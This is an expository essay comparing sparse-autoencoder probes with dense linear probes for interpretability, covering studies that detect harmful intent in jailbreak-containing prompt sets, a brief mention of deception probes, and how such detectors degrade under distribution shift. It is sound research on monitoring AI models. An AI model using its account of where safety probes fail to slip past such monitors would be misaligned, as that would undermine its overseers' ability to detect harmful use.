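The Google DeepMind study examined one concept in more depth. Smith and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether the user was asking for something harmful, regardless of whether the model would comply. The shifted set of 3,850 prompts combined the new jailbreaks and innocuous rewordings with prompts from new collections, including one of harmless requests that look toxic.

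A dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the shifted set. This surprised the team, which had expected a harder task. It also meant that sparse probes could at best match the dense probe.

A probe with a single latent could not fit the training data well. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and probes with about 20 were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. On the shifted set, however, the sparse probes did distinctly worse, while the dense probe's performance barely dropped. The team had predicted that the sparse probes would hold up better than the dense one. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

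The original SAEs were trained on general text, which the researchers suspected contained too little conversation. They trained the SAEs further on chat data, including the model's own replies. This improved the sparse probes but closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well.

A further experiment tested whether the problem lay in using so few latents. An SAE's reconstruction is the sum of all its active latents, without the error term. The team trained a dense probe on these reconstructions and compared it with a dense probe on the original activations. The table gives the AUC that the probe lost by reading the reconstruction:

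| SAE | Training data | Fresh prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, but on shifted prompts the AUC falls by 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.95. This means that on shifted prompts the probe on the original activations ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand, while the probe on the reconstruction does so in about one in twenty. The second probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so the small number of latents in a sparse probe can't be the only problem. The SAE's error term contained information that helped detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and testing on familiar prompts alone would hardly have revealed this.

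Bricken and colleagues had seen a related effect in one experiment, where a classifier that used only the error term did about as well as those that used the latents or the raw activations. They did not pursue this, but suggested that the SAE's training penalty makes latents weaker than they should be, which leaves traces of each one in the error.

### Finding flaws in the data

All three teams found latents useful for inspecting their datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the experiments above.

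The cleaning also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same accidental cues without it and done worse on the shifted set. Part of the dense probe's near-perfect performance was therefore due to an SAE, and the headline comparison understates how useful the SAE was to the project. The team doubted that it would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless it had read through the data by hand.

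Kantamneni and colleagues had similar experiences but then got the same insights without SAEs. One of their tasks was to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 on this task responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the team found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human ones tended to end in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its strongest responses also pointed to punctuation.

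Another latent appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences. It often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as acceptable or unacceptable English, and it seemed to be right about many of the disputed sentences. When the team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. An ordinary probe also exposed the labeling problem. Both the probe and the latent flagged "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the dataset marks as acceptable.

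CoLA also produced one of the study's few clear wins for a latent. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent matched the corrected labels more often than a probe with 128 latents, which in turn did considerably better than logistic regression. A probe trained on wrong labels will partly learn the mistakes, and a single latent has little capacity to do so. But the methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the others on the correctly labelled ones.

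SAEs may still be more convenient for this work. Descriptions of many latents are already online, and Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a sparse probe can reveal several separate cues where an ordinary probe reveals only the strongest one.

### The limits that the teams state

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) say they cannot rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. They describe probing as a proxy for usefulness and their study as a single data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. Like Sam Marks, they allow that even the model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage, and they hoped others would test this on small models whose true features are known. Better-tuned sparse probes might also do better, though they argue that the baselines should then be tuned as carefully. The team used test results from the standard condition to choose which SAEs and how many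 latents to use, a flaw that favours SAEs.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why their sparse probes had failed, but they suspected a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, especially if the labels reflect the judgement of whoever wrote them. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. It may also represent accidental features just as well as relevant ones, in which case limiting the number of latents would not particularly favour the relevant ones. The team also warned that its setup might be too noisy to detect small differences between SAEs, and that it could not confidently extend the result to every kind of distribution shift.

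### Have later results changed the picture?

Better SAEs have so far made little difference on the 113 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) tested a new design that learns to transform the activations before matching them to the dictionary. It did only marginally better than earlier SAEs on the same tasks.

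Noroozi and colleagues had clearer gains on SAEBench, a separate benchmark that includes 36 probing tasks. Their SAE also beat raw activations there, but they limited the raw-activation probe to the same small number of inputs as the SAE probe, which made it a much weaker baseline than a full dense probe. Their results do not support their claim that improved SAEs, including theirs, have addressed the objections of the 2025 study. They did not test scarce data, noisy labels or distribution shift, and they describe their results on the 113 tasks as consistent with the original finding.

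In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of an SAE is at fault. They compared SAEs, which work out the active latents in a single quick step, with classical sparse coding. Sparse coding runs a slower search on each input for a small set of dictionary directions that together reproduce the activations. The team used artificial data with known concepts and tested on combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training. With the true dictionary, sparse coding led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. When it had to learn the dictionary, it still beat a linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 concepts, but it fell behind with thousands. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size. Giving the slower search an SAE's dictionary barely helped, so the team concluded that the main problem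 is the dictionary.

On real language models the differences were small. The team used eight text datasets and measured accuracy:

| Model | Probe on SAE latents | Probe on raw activations | Probe on sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.63% | 95.62% | 95.79% |

The SAE figures agree with the 2025 results, and the sparse-coding figures suggest that a better dictionary method could at least match raw activations. But these tests involve no distribution shift. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts, so only artificial data supports their explanation for failures under shift.

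*SynthSAEBench* (2026) comes close to the test with known features that Kantamneni and colleagues had wanted, though it uses synthetic activations instead of a small trained model. It measures detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Ordinary probes detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Clean features certainly exist in this setting, so the gap comes from the SAEs failing to recover them well enough, not from vague concepts or bad labels.

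The gap between probes and individual latents also appears outside language. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) looked for elements of protein structure in a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Probes on raw activations had an F1 of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, while the best single latents reached 0.73 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the raw-activation score in the main part of the model and about 82% in a later part, so the latents retained most of the information, but it was spread over many of them.

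The clearest recent success for SAEs is in detection without examples of the target behaviour, a setting neither 2025 study examined. Supervised probes need such examples, and a developer may have none. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe examples and flag whatever looks unusual. For one such method, switching from raw activations to SAE latents raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. Both figures are well below the 0.999 that Smith and colleagues' dense probe achieved, though the tasks differ and that probe was trained on about 4,000 labelled prompts.

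## Why these benchmarks test access to features

Sparse probes did worse than ordinary probes on average, most worryingly on unfamiliar inputs. These results don't count against mechanistic explanation, because the benchmarks didn't test one. This is due to how probing benchmarks work, not to mistakes by the two teams.

### What the labels record

Every probing task pairs an input with a label, and in both benchmarks the label records a fact about the input. One task from Kantamneni and colleagues asks whether a named athlete plays basketball, with "yes" for Jimmy Butler and "no" for Steve Balboni. In other tasks the label depends on where a newspaper placed a headline or on the emotion in a tweet. Even the task of telling human writing from ChatGPT's is about text that Gemma, the model being probed, did not write. The team ran Gemma on each prompt and recorded its activations but did not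 use its replies, and the labels do not depend on anything Gemma does.

Smith and colleagues labelled prompts for harmful intent without considering the model's response, although this feature looks closer to behaviour because chat models often refuse harmful requests. If used to predict refusal, a perfect probe for harmful intent would be wrong whenever a jailbreak succeeded, because it would output "harmful" even though the model complied.

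The team measured how well various jailbreaks worked and preferred weaker ones for training, to make the shifted test harder. The model's behaviour therefore influenced which prompts were in the benchmark, but no probe had to predict that behaviour.

### What goes into a prediction

Write h for the activation vector and z for the few latents that a sparse probe may use. The two kinds of probe then compute:

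dense probe: probability = σ(w · h + b)

sparse probe: probability = σ(u · z + c), where the SAE computes z from h

Here σ is the logistic function, and training adjusts the numbers w, u, b and c to fit the labels. Both probes are classifiers that learn from the same labelled examples, but the sparse probe's inputs are a small selection of the features the SAE extracts from h.

Neither formula describes how the model works. The schematic explanation of refusal does, because it has component A passing a signal to component B. If A is supposed to detect dangerous vocabulary, a researcher can predict that a jailbreak written entirely in innocent words will leave A inactive and that the model will comply. If the model refuses anyway, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. No result in the main probe comparisons could have refuted an explanation in this way, because nobody derived a prediction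 from one.

The main comparisons did not use the latents' descriptions, because both teams chose latents by statistics alone. Shuffling all the descriptions in the dictionary, so that the latent for living rooms carried the description for laboratory equipment, would have left every sparse probe's score unchanged. So even if a list of described latents counts as a modest explanation, these scores don't test it. A language model did use the descriptions in the small pruning experiment.

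### Replacing the later layers

The same point has a more general form. Split the model at the layer where the researchers attach the probe. The earlier layers turn a prompt x into activations h, and the later layers turn h into the model's output:

h = f(x),  output = g(h)

The researchers collect pairs of h and the label y, fit the probe to some of the pairs and score it on others. The SAE, once trained, computes its latents from h alone. So for either kind of probe:

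score = F(joint distribution of h and y in training, joint distribution of h and y in testing)

The joint distribution specifies how often each activation occurs with each label. F is the whole procedure of choosing latents, fitting the probe and computing the AUC. The function g does not appear anywhere.

Both teams ran their main experiments at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Suppose someone replaced all the later layers with new ones that made the model refuse every request, even for a bread recipe. The dense probe for harmful intent would still have an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted prompts, and the sparse probes would still score lower by the same margin. The scores would also be the same if the new layers made the model help with every request or give the same one-word answer to every prompt.

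The correct explanation of refusal differs between the original model and the one that refuses everything, and the other two models never refuse. Since the benchmark gives all four models the same scores, its scores can't be evidence for one explanation of refusal over another.

A probe's score can also change without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose an engineer added a number to the layer-20 vector to record whether the prompt names a place in Manhattan, and kept later layers from using it. Probes for that property would then score perfectly, but the model would produce the same text as before. The added number is like the unused unit h2 in the toy network.

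An intervention doesn't have this blind spot. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the importance of a component a by its effect on some measure m of the output:

effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

The first term is the value of m when the researchers set the component to a′ during the run, and the second is its value when they leave the component unchanged. When m measures the language model's own output, they have to run the later layers to compute either value. In the model that always answers "cheese", every component at layer 20 would have zero effect, even though probes there still worked perfectly.

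The invariance assumes that the SAE stays the same, but an SAE's training can depend on the later layers. Smith and colleagues trained some of their SAEs on replies that the model had written, and a model with different later layers would have written different replies. Some researchers also train SAEs to preserve a model's final output, which depends on the later layers.

A more serious objection is that the two halves of a network are trained together. The early layers adjust to whatever helps the later ones predict text, so information that is easy to read at layer 20 is often there because later layers use it. A good probe score is therefore a reasonable hint about where to look, but it can't confirm that the network uses the information. Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT, for example, but BERT apparently did not need them.

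A probing benchmark measures access to features. That is still useful, since a company that wants to flag harmful requests may not care whether the model uses the same signal as the probe.

### Would perfect latents have helped?

Sam Marks's objection concerns the SAE rather than the later layers. He said that even a perfect SAE might not have helped sparse probes much. According to Marks, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true, though he found the arguments for it rather weak. This hypothesis is about classifiers and could be tested without a neural network.

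A sparse probe could do worse than a dense probe under distribution shift even if every SAE latent were exactly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are fifty kinds of harmful request and a flawless SAE has one latent for each. Twenty of these kinds account for 90% of the harmful prompts in the training data, but only 60% in a new collection. A sparse probe limited to the twenty latents for these kinds can recognise at most 90% of the harmful prompts in training and 60% of the new ones. A dense probe can also learn about the other thirty kinds from the remaining 10% of harmful training prompts.

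A perfect dictionary would also include perfect latents for irrelevant things. The question-mark latent that the DeepMind team found, for example, would have predicted harmlessness well only until the test data changed. Having the right concepts in the dictionary is therefore not enough for a statistical selection rule to pick the ones that will remain relevant.

Marks's other point, that a probe used only as a classifier does not count as interpretability, depends on how one defines interpretability. He later defined it in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation". The sparse probes in the main comparisons hardly meet this definition either, because people could use the latents without understanding them.

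Marks was working on a different kind of test before these benchmarks appeared, since the first version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* dates from 2024. This suggests that he didn't define mechanistic understanding to exclude the benchmarks just because the field had done badly on them. His reason for the distinction also applies well beyond SAEs. When researchers can easily observe a problem in a model's behaviour and have suitable data, ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing it, and he sees little reason to expect interpretability to do better. He expects interpretability to be more useful when researchers can't get the right data, for example when an accidental cue is present in every training example.

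### The model's concept and the benchmark's concept

A commenter under the DeepMind team's post imagined a model that has no concept of harmful intent but has a very similar one, "schmarmful intent". The two concepts might have a correlation of 0.98. A perfect SAE would find the model's concept, and the benchmark would penalise the SAE wherever that concept disagreed with the human labels.

To see what this would do to the scores, take 1,000 unfamiliar prompts on which the two concepts disagree more often, in 100 cases. These might be crime stories, which the model treats as dangerous and the labels do not. Suppose that the model refuses exactly when its own concept applies, and that a dense probe trained on the human labels gets 990 of them right:

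| Predictor | Agrees with the human labels | Agrees with the model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for the model's own concept | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Dense probe trained on the labels | 990 of 1,000 | 890 to 910 of 1,000 |

The benchmark would rank the dense probe first, although the latent is better for predicting what the model will do. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea would help the general predict their actions, but it might not help much in getting them to fight honourably by the general's own standards.

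The thought experiment shows that latents can score low for at least two reasons: the dictionary is bad, or the model's concepts don't match the labels. The benchmark can't distinguish between them. The thought experiment doesn't show that such a mismatch occurred in Gemma.

The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after it has read part of a prompt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends similar tasks, including predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an undesired behaviour. If the labels recorded refusals, replacing the later layers would change the labels and so could change the score. But a dense probe trained on refusals could still succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies refusal in the training data. Behavioural labels are therefore an improvement, but comparing classifiers on them still doesn't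 test an explanation.

The opposite error is also possible, because a latent can win on a concept the model never uses. Another thought experiment, from an online discussion of SAEs, involves a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty quantities, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use these quantities to decide which shapes to draw. These later layers never use the concept of a giraffe, only values of those quantities that happen to produce one.

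Suppose researchers train an SAE on the second half while people ask for many different animals. The SAE may well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". These latents would do very well on a probing benchmark with tasks such as "did the user ask for a giraffe?", because each one identifies the animal. But they would be a misleading account of how the network draws.

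The difference matters for extrapolation. If someone sets the fifty quantities to the values for a unicorn, the network will draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A researcher who knew about the fifty quantities could predict this, but one with a list of animal latents could not, because the list contains no unicorn.

The example is unusually hard for SAEs because the network does only one job and all fifty quantities matter every time. Someone replied in the same discussion that a language model has a huge number of jobs and does roughly one at a time, so most of its variables should be inactive on any given input, which is the kind of structure SAEs are designed to find. This is a reason to hope that many latents in language models correspond to variables the models use, but a probe's score can't establish which ones do.

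### What a good dictionary should have achieved

Researchers had hoped that SAEs would reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply and ideally break activations down completely. Neel Nanda, the DeepMind researcher who debated Marks and co-authored both 2025 studies, considered the first hope still promising. He used unfamiliar prompts to test the other two, and in his view the SAEs failed.

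There is a good case for this view, because if a dictionary contains the model's concepts, a property as important to a chat model as harmful intent should be a simple combination of a few of them. Nanda would have accepted a small gap, but he interpreted the clear gap as a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He argued that even in the first case, anyone who justifies SAEs on practical grounds has to show that they help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests.

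The experiment on SAE reconstructions strengthens his case because the example of the fifty kinds of harm doesn't apply to it. The probe in that experiment could use any number of latents, and it still missed useful information that the SAE had left in its error term. A mismatch between human labels and the model's concepts can't fully explain this either, since a complete decomposition would have preserved the information the dense probe used, however people label it.

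This is good evidence against the SAEs in question, and the invariance argument does not rebut it. Whether a dictionary captures everything in h depends only on h and the dictionary, not on the later layers, so a probing benchmark is a suitable way to test it. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and imprecise latents should lower people's opinion of SAEs specifically, if they had not expected these problems.

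A claim about mechanism also concerns what the later layers do with h, and the evidence bears on such claims only indirectly, through the latents that researchers often use to write their explanations. Marks and colleagues, for example, studied how two models make verbs agree with their subjects, and traced the behaviour to networks of interacting latents, called circuits. In the smaller model, Pythia-70M, about 100 units accounted for most of the performance. But those units included the SAE's error terms, and the model's performance suffered severely when the researchers removed these terms from the running total that passes between layers. An explanation that used only the named latents would have left out something the model's performance depended on.

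A poor dictionary can lead to poor explanations only if the explanations use it. Huang and Chang established which tokens affected a vision model's count by patching whole activation vectors, without an SAE, so a better or worse score for sparse probes would not have affected their result.

### A contest that uses human understanding

Marks does accept one kind of probing experiment on unfamiliar data as a fair test of interpretability, in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to approve relevant ones for a classifier or remove irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues' pruning experiment was a small version of this, with a language model in place of the person. *Sparse Feature Circuits* contains a larger one, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

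The classifier has to tell professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Marks and colleagues made this difficult by training the classifier only on male professors and female nurses. Gender then predicts every training label, so the labelled data doesn't favour a classifier for profession over one for gender. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

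SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the most influential latents.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same biased data, with the ablations in place.

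For Pythia-70M the first step produced 67 latents, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. Many of these promoted language associated with women. For Gemma-2-2B they rejected 43 of 46. They never used a labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor to make these choices. The table gives accuracy on the test set, both overall and for whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
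|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random latents removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The concept bottleneck, a rival method, gives the classifier only a measure of how closely a text matches each concept in a list. The original Pythia classifier's answers matched gender 87% of the time, so it was mostly detecting gender. After SHIFT and retraining, its answers matched gender 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The retrained classifier was about as good as one trained on balanced data. Removing random latents did not help, so the choice of latents mattered.

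The team also tried the method on individual neurons, the network's original units, but could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the neurons most involved in detecting gender, overall accuracy on Pythia reached only 75.5%, because those neurons also helped identify the profession.

SHIFT tests understanding better than the probe benchmarks do because a judgement about causes leads to a prediction that can fail. The researchers in effect predicted that the classifier would work on male nurses once it could no longer use certain latents, and their labelled training data included no male nurses. However, they were explaining a classifier they had built on part of a language model, not the language model's own behaviour, and the model's layers after the classifier's input still made no difference. The explanation was also thin, since for this purpose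 they needed only a list of influential latents and a rough idea of what each one detected.

### Deleting the gendered words

A much simpler method works about as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training biographies, then training an ordinary probe on Pythia, gives 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. The simpler method achieved this with a probe at layer 1. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, its overall accuracy was 86.5%.

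The same post contains evidence that SHIFT itself did something similar. Ten of the 55 latents that the researchers removed from Pythia belonged to the embedding, where each token becomes a vector before the model combines information from different words. Removing these ten alone gave an accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Removing the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy for the worst group fell to 58.5%. In a different model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after gendered words were deleted, so this task hardly requires a language model.

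The deletion method requires someone to already know that gender is the problem, whereas a person using SHIFT might discover this by inspecting the latents. Marks doesn't put much weight on that advantage, because he is not sure that interpretability is useful for discovering correlations like the one between gender and profession. He was more impressed that SHIFT could remove a known correlation without labelled data that separated the two, though deleting words doesn't need such data either.

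In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks accepts the criticism and compares SHIFT to saliency maps, images meant to highlight the parts of a picture a network relies on. These maps looked convincing until researchers found that untrained networks produced equally convincing ones, which suggested that the maps were mostly detecting edges. He worries that SHIFT may likewise be "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where it works and deletion fails. He also concedes that other methods would beat SHIFT if researchers could collect or generate biographies of male nurses. He considers the comparison fair only when every method has the same restricted data.

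Later work has extended SHIFT, but some of it has moved away from testing human understanding. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and added a task on Amazon reviews. Marks and Nanda are both among the co-authors. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

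score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

For the original Pythia experiment without retraining, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. For Gemma it would be about 0.30.

Karvonen and colleagues also offered a faster version that replaces the judge with a probe trained to detect gender, which selects the latents. This version needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the latents. It is a sensible way to compare SAEs, and *SAEBench* (2025) uses an automated form of SHIFT to measure whether an SAE has separate latents for distinct concepts. But such tests again measure the dictionary more than anyone's ability to predict a model's behavior from an explanation.

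A more recent experiment comes closer to the original idea. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that blocking latents for artifacts in the data improved ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, while blocking the same number of latents related to mortality made it worse. This suggests that the effect depended on what the latents represented, not just how many were blocked. The experiment compared both interventions with standard fine-tuning, but not with deleting the corresponding words from the text.

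## What the negative results do and do not imply

Smith and colleagues predicted that sparse probes would hold up better than dense ones on unfamiliar prompts, but the dense probes held up better. The comparison measured access to features, so it did not directly test mechanistic explanation. The result could still be indirect evidence about mechanistic explanation, since some reasons for the prediction concerned how networks work.

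### Four assumptions behind one prediction

The prediction depended on at least four assumptions:

1. The property, such as harmful intent, is a simple function of a few of the model's concepts.
2. The SAE has learned those concepts and represents each one cleanly.
3. The latents for these concepts respond to the same things after the distribution shift as before it.
4. A probe limited to a few latents tends to pick up the true signal and ignore accidental correlations.

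The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906: a failed experiment shows that a group of assumptions contains a mistake, but not which assumption is mistaken. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a researcher gives each of the four an independent 80% chance of being true, and that sparse probes win only if all four are true. The chance of a win is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so a loss was the likelier result from the start. After a loss, the researcher's belief in any one assumption should fall from 0.80 to

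(0.80 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.66

The researcher now knows that at least one assumption is false, but should still think that each of them is probably true.

Smith and colleagues reasoned about the failure by dividing what a probe can learn into three kinds of pattern. Noise is peculiar to the training examples. Spurious correlations hold for all data of the familiar kind but break under the shift, and the true signal holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on fresh prompts of the familiar kind, so noise was not the problem. The sparse probes must have been worse at finding the true signal among the spurious correlations. The team's possible explanations correspond to three of the four assumptions, and Kantamneni and colleagues' French test bears on the remaining one:

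| Assumption | How it may have failed | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few concepts are enough | Harmful intent combines many concepts, or depends on the labellers' values | The dense probe generalised very well, which would be odd if the labels were arbitrary |
| The SAE learned them | Its latents are unclean, or some concepts are missing | Probes on SAE reconstructions lost accuracy under the shift |
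| The latents survive the shift | A latent responds only to the familiar form of a concept | The "living room" latent was inactive on the French phrase |
| Sparsity favours true signal | Accidental features have latents that are just as good | A question-mark latent was among the best predictors until the team cleaned the data |

If the failure occurred because the SAE learned the concepts badly or missed some, better training might solve the problem. If harmful intent is not a simple function of the model's concepts, even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe much, and Smith and colleagues thought this could be a fundamental problem for SAEs. If accidental latents caused the failure, removing them should help, but the team had in effect already done that by cleaning its data.

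A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* pointed out that the study also assumes one layer suits every task. It used the layer where ordinary probes did best on average. If the model represents some concept with a few clean features only at an earlier layer, a sparse probe at the chosen layer has no suitable features to select, while a dense probe can still combine many weak clues. A respondent agreed that this favours dense probes somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference.

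With artificial data, researchers can make some of these assumptions true by construction. In the experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the label depended on exactly one concept. This concept might always appear with a second concept during training and with a third during testing, so a classifier that had learned to detect the second concept would fail. When the team used the true dictionary, accuracy stayed high with as many as 10,000 concepts. This result supports part of the original reasoning, because good features did generalise when the researchers knew they were good. It doesn't test the fourth assumption, since the classifier could use every concept in the dictionary.

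The same experiments give a reason to doubt that more data will fix SAEs. In a test with 100 concepts, classical sparse coding recovered them almost perfectly once it had about a thousand training examples. SAEs did worse than ordinary probes no matter how many examples they had.

### How much a loss should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare what the same result implies for different claims. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Take two claims and give each a starting probability of 0.5:

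| Claim | Chance that sparse probes win if it is true | Chance that they win if it is false | Belief after a loss | Belief after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic explanations extrapolate better than behavioural evidence | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Current SAEs isolate the concepts users want | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

For the extrapolation claim, the chance of a loss is 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.70 if it is false, so belief after a loss is:

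(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.48

The loss barely changes this belief because a loss was almost as likely either way. Whether sparse probes win depends mainly on the dictionary, the labels and how researchers choose latents. The example uses slightly different probabilities, 0.35 and 0.30, because a network whose mechanisms people can describe may also be easier to break down into clean concepts. A reader who thinks this connection is stronger could use 0.50 and 0.25, for example, and a loss would then lower belief to 0.40. But that reader should be able to explain why good mechanistic explanations would make sparse probes so much more likely to win.

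Many weak results can together provide strong evidence. Each loss multiplies the odds on the extrapolation claim by 0.65/0.70, so ten independent losses would lower belief in it to about 0.32. A single loss lowers belief in the claim about current SAEs just as far.

Losses are weaker evidence when the tests share an assumption. Suppose all ten tests use the same family of SAEs, and there is a 60% chance that these SAEs are too poor to win any test. If they are good enough, sparse probes win each test with probability 0.875 if the extrapolation claim is true and 0.75 if it is false. The overall chance of winning a single test is still 0.35 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false. But after ten losses in a row, belief in the claim is almost exactly 0.50, which is higher than after one loss. Ten losses would be extremely unlikely with good SAEs, so they show that the SAEs are poor, and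 poor SAEs lose whether or not the claim is true.

This calculation assumes that SAE quality is independent of the extrapolation claim. If the chance of poor SAEs were 55% when the claim is true and 65% when it is false, ten losses would leave belief in the claim at about 0.46, and further losses would hardly lower it.

The two studies from early 2025 shared an underlying model, a layer, a collection of SAEs, a method for selecting latents and two authors. Smith and colleagues cite a similar result from Apollo Research, in which ordinary probes detected deception better than SAE probes. That result is more independent because it involves a different team and concept, though it also depends on an SAE.

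### What the results support

The losses are much stronger evidence about current SAEs. A team that wants to flag harmful prompts and has a few thousand labelled examples should start with a dense probe, which takes little compute to run and was close to perfect in the DeepMind test. Smith and colleagues expected such probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models.

The results also show that these SAEs lose relevant information. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) later found the same problem for a very different property, whether a particular document was part of a model's fine-tuning data. Detectors trained on SAE reconstructions did worse, and detectors trained on the error term recovered much of the lost signal. The error term was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model families. Document length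 and word choice did not explain the pattern. A privacy check that used only latents could therefore miss evidence present in the activations.

But losing information does not always make a classifier worse. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that the interpretability company Goodfire built for the Japanese technology company Rakuten to detect personal information in users' messages. They label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. To protect users' privacy, Goodfire trained the probes only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probe detected more of the personal information in the real messages than the probes on raw activations did, including attention-pooled ones, and Rakuten put it into use.

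Goodfire had not expected this and offered several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The dictionary was also smaller relative to the activation vector, and much of the text was in Japanese, which the underlying model does not officially support. In a test on synthetic English text, the SAE probe did not beat the raw-activation probe. A small language model Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe on one measure and beat it on another. So a raw-activation probe is a sensible default, but a team whose real data will differ greatly from its training data has reason to try an SAE probe as well.

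### What a win would have shown

Goodfire's result is a win for sparse features under distribution shift, but it is weak evidence for the extrapolation claim, hardly stronger than the losses are against it. In the Bayesian example, a win raises belief in the claim only from 0.50 to 0.54. A random forest, another classifier built from decision trees, learned from labelled examples which latents to use. Nobody at Goodfire derived a prediction from an account of how the model processes addresses. Citing this win as a success for mechanistic explanation is therefore the same mistake as citing the DeepMind result as a failure of it.

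Positive results can also fail to hold up. Kantamneni and Engels say that promising SAE results misled them several times, and that the advantage disappeared each time they built a stronger baseline. At one stage, SAE probes seemed to do better on very noisy datasets, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers chose methods by validation score.

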